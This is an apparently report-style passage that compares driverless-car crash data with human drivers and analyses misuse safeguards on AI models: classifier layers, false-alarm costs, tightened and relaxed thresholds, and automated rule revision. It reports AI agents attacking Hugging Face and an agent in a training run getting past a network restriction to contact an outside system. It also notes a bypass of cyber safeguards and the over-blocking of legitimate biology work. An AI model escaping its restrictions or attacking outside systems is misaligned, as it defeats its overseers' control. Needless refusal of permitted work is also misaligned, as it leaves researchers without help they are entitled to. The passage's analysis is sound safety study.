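The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The human benchmark combines 2023 crash and mileage records from four counties with hourly traffic data, with human crash rates weighted to match where and when Waymo drives.

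| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average, and Waymo drives a larger share of its miles at night than most people do. People who drove where and when Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those counties. Without weighting for this, the 82% reduction would be roughly 69% to 75%. The figures also suggest that Cruise's night-time limit was less cautious than it looked, because it put the cars on emptier streets but at the hours when human drivers crash most often.

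*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) sorted crashes into eleven types. Waymo's website sorts the company's injury crashes into the same types, covering 220.6 million miles up to March 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 340 | 13 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 139 | 73 |
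| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 57 | 11 |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 |

Waymo improved least on rear-end crashes, probably because a careful car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

### Criticisms and replies

Waymo's own researchers made the 127-million-mile comparison, so the IIHS study of July 2026 is an important check. The IIHS researchers read the federal crash reports themselves and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo replied in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that this confirmed its own earlier finding of 79% fewer injury crashes.

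The IIHS results varied by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage data, as the company's own researchers did. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the share of crashes of each type, but this method can't show whether crashes have become rarer overall.

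Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, and it adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes on its website would be about 73%. Some of its cars also travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. Waymo responds that its cars have fewer airbag deployments than human drivers by just as large a percentage, and that this measure needs no correction and doesn't depend on who is inside.

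The average human driver may also be too easy a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Waymo says its comparison is meant to show how its cars change current safety, and that it uses its safety case to judge whether they are safe enough. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent car models, almost the same as the 92% reduction compared with all drivers.

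These results cover only the roads and weather in the comparison. The cars drove only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo excludes motorways from the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans then suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound,

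3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death would show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

Waymo had driven over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in July. But at least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of another Waymo. With two deaths, the test requires about 578 million miles, which Waymo would reach around the start of 2028 at the same pace.

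The test is somewhat too strict if it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo. When two human-driven cars collide and a driver dies, the national rate includes the miles of both cars, but if one of the cars were a Waymo, Waymo's rate would include only that car's miles. The right human rate for comparison also depends on the place. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the average fatal-crash rate for large US cities is about three times Boston's, so a test in Boston would take roughly three times as many miles as one using that average.

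A harder problem is that the miles come from many versions of the software, and a new version may drive differently from the old one. A version that ran for only three months would collect about 50 million miles. Even if nobody died, those miles would show only that the version's death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

Waymo accepts that fatal crashes are too rare for a direct comparison with human drivers. Serious injuries are probably the best proxy for deaths. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 50. The cars therefore probably prevent deaths too, because many of the same kinds of crash cause both serious injuries and deaths.

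### Cruise loses its permits

Less than eight weeks after California's utilities commission lifted the limits on Cruise, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as designed after such a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). This safety measure depended on nobody being under the car.

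Cruise met DMV officials the next day, 3 October 2023. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

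On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

The permits let California quickly restore the old restrictions without first proving that Cruise's cars crashed too often. That would have been hard for anyone outside the company to prove. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but had no mileage data from which to calculate a crash rate. The DMV's decision depended on what it knew about a single crash, and Cruise had controlled most of that information.

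### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it removed these safety monitors from the first few cars. Removing them gradually limits the harm if the software is worse than expected, but Tesla has published much less evidence of safety than Waymo.

In October 2025 Tesla told investors that its Austin cars had driven more than 250,000 miles, all with a monitor on board. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the parts of Austin it serves have 3.35 injury crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it matched them, Tesla would need about 900,000 miles without an injury crash. It would have to drive those miles without monitors, because a monitor may prevent the crashes that the test is meant to count. Tesla also had NHTSA withhold the crash descriptions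 in its early reports as confidential.

Federal rules don't stop a company from doing this. NHTSA requires crash reports and can order a recall, but it does not approve driverless cars in advance. Companies also don't have to report how many miles their cars drive or whether a human was supervising. IIHS found in July 2026 that only Waymo was supplying its driverless mileage.

California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial use. Tesla had no driverless permit there in early 2026 and kept drivers in its San Francisco Bay Area cars. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also declare an area closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This restores a limit on the service area during the emergency.

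### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars drove past such buses, sometimes after stopping. By late November the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

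Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of more than 3,000 cars in December. The recall consisted of that update, so the cars stayed on the road. The district had already recorded five violations after Waymo said it had made changes, and it asked the company to stay away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Waymo refused, saying that there had been no collisions and that it was better than human drivers around school buses.

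By late January the count had reached 23, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). That month a Waymo also struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries, and no school bus appeared to be involved. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

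Later in 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but only violations that somebody catches lead to citations, and few school buses run in the summer.

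Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 3,000 a week, it would take ten weeks without a violation to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters led to one. Until then, the district's request was a reasonable temporary rule, since it would have cost Waymo only a few hours of business around schools. The company's crash statistics could not show whether the fix worked, because none of the violations had ended in a crash.

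### Updating a safety case from the road

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in a safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. A count of injuries is a lagging indicator because it rises only after people are hurt. A count of how often taxis pass stopped school buses can be a leading indicator because it gives warning before a collision.

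Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how such indicators could change confidence in a claim while a car is driving. Their example is a learned system that detects construction cones. They divide the evidence for the claim into three parts that add up to 1:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

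uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of observations that support the claim, and s is the number that count against it. In testing, the system detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.96 and almost no uncertainty. Herd and colleagues then added some uncertainty by hand because the test images might not represent real roads.

In a simulated drive, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the system misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 in the claim and an uncertainty of 0.17. If two of the ten are violations, belief falls to 0.67 and disbelief rises to 0.17. The method first adds these frames to the earlier evidence, which reduces uncertainty. It then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the violations.

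The second step makes confidence fall quickly. If five of ten frames were violations and engineers simply added them to the test results, the success rate would drop only from 95.7% to 95.5%. In the simulation, belief fell at once when the system missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another, and then recovered slowly over clean frames. A short night drive provided little evidence, so much of the uncertainty remained. Herd and colleagues suggest that operators could add human supervision or avoid certain situations when disbelief passes a set level. The indicator would then be a reinstatement condition.

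The monitor could count missed cones only because the simulator recorded where all the cones were. A real car has no such record, so it would need another sensor or a later human check. A system that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would stay within the violation threshold, and confidence in it would keep rising. The method also assumes that each group of frames is independent of the next, although consecutive groups may show the same cones. Because it deliberately gives violations more weight than ordinary statistics would, engineers can't read the result as the probability that the claim is true.

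A single confidence figure can also hide a weakness that appears only in certain conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the operating domain into situations, such as a windy night without rain, and keep a separate record for each. When they applied this method to a system that detects people and vehicles in road images, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that the overall failure rate had hidden. A separate record for stopped school buses would likewise show a problem that Waymo's average crash rate does not. But the number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition added, so ten conditions produce 1,024. If each situation needed 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers would have to collect more than 3 million, and the rarest situations would take the longest to test.

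## Misuse safeguards on general-purpose AI models

Like a driverless taxi, a chatbot can hurt people by making a mistake, but it can also help someone who wants to hurt people. The companies behind general-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude therefore block certain requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and breaking into computers. These hazard-specific rules started out broad and block a lot of harmless work, and the companies have begun to relax them. Unlike a charged cloud, people who want dangerous help can change their approach when the rules change.

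### Precautionary thresholds

Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this. But Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger and activated the protections. This follows the "Prove It's Safe" approach of the lightning rules. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

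OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability, but it reasoned that successive small improvements could add up to a large one. It later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

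SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, independently tested ChatGPT agent. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On some of the other tests, the agent apparently did much less work before answering, and it scored lower than o3. Those results may therefore understate what it could do.

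*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that OpenAI was relying on its safeguards for the first time, rather than only on the model's lack of ability. A faulty safeguard does little harm if the model is too weak to help an attacker, but OpenAI could no longer count on that, so any later relaxation has to meet a higher standard.

### What the safeguards catch

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two monitors that check every conversation. The first is a classifier, a small, fast AI system that picks out anything related to biology. The second is a slower reasoning model that decides whether that content is dangerous.

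| Layer | Cases used in the test | Share handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own training | Difficult requests written by expert testers | 88% |
| First monitor | Biology text in a sample resembling ordinary use | 96% |
| Second monitor | Borderline cases, and some that had fooled an earlier version | 84% |

If these layers failed independently, a dangerous request would get through about

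0.12 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.84) ≈ 2%

of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because OpenAI chose hard cases for two of the tests. It could also be higher, because a request worded to mislead one AI model may mislead another, which would be a common-cause failure. OpenAI also bans users who try to get help with biological weapons. It expects a real attacker to need weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives its staff time to notice.

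### The cost in refused work

About 35% of the cases that OpenAI's second monitor flagged in its test were harmless. OpenAI accepted this to catch more of the dangerous cases, and said it would sometimes block safe uses.

In ordinary use, the number of harmless requests a classifier blocks for every dangerous one it catches depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 84 of them and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones will block about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 60 for every dangerous one it catches.

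*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) tested classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden uses. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude's users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

Anthropic drew the line much more cautiously for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards passed a request to a weaker model, which the company calls a fallback, in under 5% of sessions. The figure includes justified fallbacks and averages over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost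 all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could lose access to it for most of a day's work. Legitimate research can also look dangerous. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

Users can report false alarms only if they know a safeguard has acted. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's limits on requests about developing advanced AI models. After AI researchers complained, it made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

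### Tightening and relaxing Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" much as engineers do. It sets a classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to reach the model. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The classifiers first became stricter. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming. The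 government lifted the controls on 30 June.

In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results and help doctors with clinical questions, but it still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

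| Change | Evidence the company published | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3, May 2025 | Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests | Outside testers, and rewards for finding weaknesses |
| OpenAI applies "High" safeguards, July 2025 | Catch rates and false alarms on hard cases | SecureBio and 16 expert testers |
| Anthropic tightens the cyber classifier, June 2026 | It blocks the reported method over 99% of the time | A US government centre tested the old and new versions |
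| Anthropic relaxes the biology classifier, August 2026 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Unnamed outside experts commented on the changes |

The relaxation had the weakest published evidence of the four. An 85% fall in false alarms could mean the classifier had learned to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, or that Anthropic had made it less sensitive. In the earlier example, an 85% cut would reduce false alarms from 5,000 to 750, whether the classifier still caught 84 dangerous requests or only 70. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still "generally" blocks dangerous content, but it gives no miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, Anthropic would need to test it on 3,000 varied ones and find no misses.

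Even that test would measure only an average, while an attacker looks for the requests that work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a better measure, the number of serious weaknesses skilled testers find per thousand attempts. Of the four systems it compares, the one designed for real use had the lowest rate and needed the least computing power. Publishing this rate for the old and new biology classifiers would have greatly strengthened the case for relaxing the rule.

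Anthropic's cyber rules can also change when nobody has learned anything new about the hazard. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. If a competitor releases a model that can find them, blocking Fable 5 protects fewer people, and defenders may benefit if Fable 5 can find them too. Relaxing the rule in response is sensible for one company at one time, but if every company uses the others' models as its baseline, they could all relax their rules step by step, much as NASA did with O-ring erosion.

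### Wider access for vetted users

Companies can also keep a rule for the public and relax it for people they have checked. Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes exemptions from its classifiers for customers whose legitimacy, security and past conduct it has reviewed. Anthropic continues to monitor these customers and can switch the classifiers back on if it finds possible misuse. OpenAI planned similar access for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences, but would still block help with weapons.

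By late 2026, Anthropic was selling the same model at two levels of protection. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only approved users can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later announced a newer version for vetted organisations. It has also since let security teams apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several other models.

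OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cyber risk, which is a higher level than "High". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In its announcement, OpenAI says it plans to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

In the rover's formula, p × m × h, vetting lowers p, the chance that a request is dangerous, so the company can tolerate a larger m, the chance that the safeguard misses a dangerous request. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests from the public is dangerous, but only 1 in a million from vetted laboratories. Laboratories with no classifier then pose the same risk per request as the public with a classifier that misses 1% of dangerous requests. The comparison fails if somebody steals a laboratory's account, or if a dangerous insider has equipment and training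 that make h much larger. Companies therefore need evidence about how well they check customers and protect accounts, and they have published little of it.

### Could the novice trial justify a relaxation?

Evidence that models don't help novices much would support a larger relaxation. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

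These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without, so one more success in the first group would have made the results almost equal. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better. As a ratio, people with models could have been anywhere from one-fifth as likely to succeed to nearly three times as likely. The study would have needed more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

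The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But the group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out that the models gave some help. A small increase in a novice's chance of success matters more when the possible harm is an epidemic. The trial also tested only novices, while OpenAI's safeguards also cover experts who want to modify or spread a known disease.

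The study's results also apply only to the models its participants used. By August 2026, Anthropic was saying that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker significant help. A battery test can remain useful for years if the battery doesn't change, but AI companies replace their models within months. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5, which is less time than it takes to recruit, train and test hundreds of novices.

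Regulators and companies could still use the trial for older models. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and a trial of that generation of models is relevant evidence. But the trial can't settle whether Opus 4 is below the threshold, because its interval includes a near tripling of the success rate. For newer models, companies could run quick laboratory tests on single tasks with each release, and use occasional large trials to check whether the quick tests predict what people can do in practice.

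### Changes made on other grounds

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the ASL system. It dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

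Like the 2025 executive order on nuclear regulation, this relaxation was driven by policy, and Anthropic did not claim that the hazard had become smaller. The change may still be reasonable if a pause by one company would achieve nothing, but it makes Anthropic's caution depend on its rivals' progress.

Critics had made a related complaint in May 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, before it reached ASL-3, but released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without a public definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company was open about that revision, but a commitment gives outsiders little assurance if the company can rewrite it before it applies.

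OpenAI's restart of training in August 2026 was closer to relaxing a rule because protection had improved. After its AI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks. It also stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work on its most capable models, saying it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

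The new controls had therefore failed to prevent another incident within 23 days of the restart. Pausing again was the right response, but confidence is a poor condition for resuming because outsiders can't check it. A better condition would be that the controls pass a test whose results an independent reviewer can see.

### Safety cases for models that keep changing

Some researchers want AI companies to justify such decisions in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual kind is hard to write for AI. Aircraft designers specify what a component should do and then check that it does, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier can update a model without telling the company that relies on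 it.

Lee and colleagues offer templates for these problems. One compares the AI system with whatever people used before, and another sets out how to update the case when the model changes. The update template would help with the novice trial by tying a claim such as "this model cannot help a novice produce a virus" to a named model, so that the claim is automatically reopened at the next release. The comparison template needs more care, because a company that keeps replacing its baseline with the latest model could hide a large total increase in risk.

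In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies safety cases to training as well as to finished products. This matters because, in the September incident, the agent reached an outside system during a training run, before the model's release.

### Rules that revise themselves

Other researchers are automating the revision of safety rules for AI agents, which run programs or control robots on a user's behalf. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and a set of past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The software finds the rules' false alarms and misses, looks for features that distinguish them, and proposes small edits. In one example, a rule blocks every program that contacts the internet. The software adds an exception for programs that install standard packages, then a new rule for programs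 that read passwords and contact an outside computer.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 191 runs of computer code and 100 runs of a simulated household robot. They scored the rules with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of unsafe runs that the rules catch.

| Rules | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed | F1 |
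|---|---|---|---|
| Code, written by experts | 31 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Code, after revision | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Robot, written by experts | 0 | 35 | 0.49 |
| Robot, after revision | 4 | 3 | 0.93 |

The experts' rules were too strict for code and far too lenient for the robot, and the software corrected both problems. It also produces readable rules, so a reviewer can inspect each relaxation before it takes effect. Ten practitioners rated the rules 4.8 out of 5 for how easy they were to modify, compared with 2.7 for an AI classifier.

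The scores probably overstate how well the method works. Ma and colleagues say these results come from runs that the software had not used to revise the rules. But the experts' robot rules caught 17 unsafe runs and missed 35, which together make up all 52 unsafe robot runs in the data, so at least the robot test seems to include runs the software had already learned from. In a separate test, the researchers held back a random 30% of the runs, and F1 fell to 0.96 for code and 0.84 for the robot. The revised rules missed about one unsafe run in 12 for code and one in nine for the robot.

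Even a random split is a fairly easy test, because the held-back runs come from the same collection as the others. The safe code runs were also artificial. An AI model wrote them after the researchers told it to avoid the features the rules check for. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of a similar system.

Qu and colleagues revised an agent's safeguards using failures from one set of tasks, then tested the revised safeguards on a different set, AgentHarm. The agent's harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8%, and the share of harmful requests it refused rose from 78% to 86%.

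F1 is also a questionable target for misuse safeguards, because it weights false alarms and misses equally. When two rule sets have the same F1, AutoSpec chooses the one with higher precision, which favours fewer false alarms. That may suit an agent that tidies files, but a company guarding against biological weapons would want to set a limit on misses first, then reduce false alarms without exceeding it.

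Attackers make it even riskier to tune safeguards to past cases. An exception that was harmless in every recorded run may become dangerous once people learn about it and disguise their requests to fit. Before a company adopts an automatic relaxation, it should tell skilled testers the new rule and have them try to misuse the exception.
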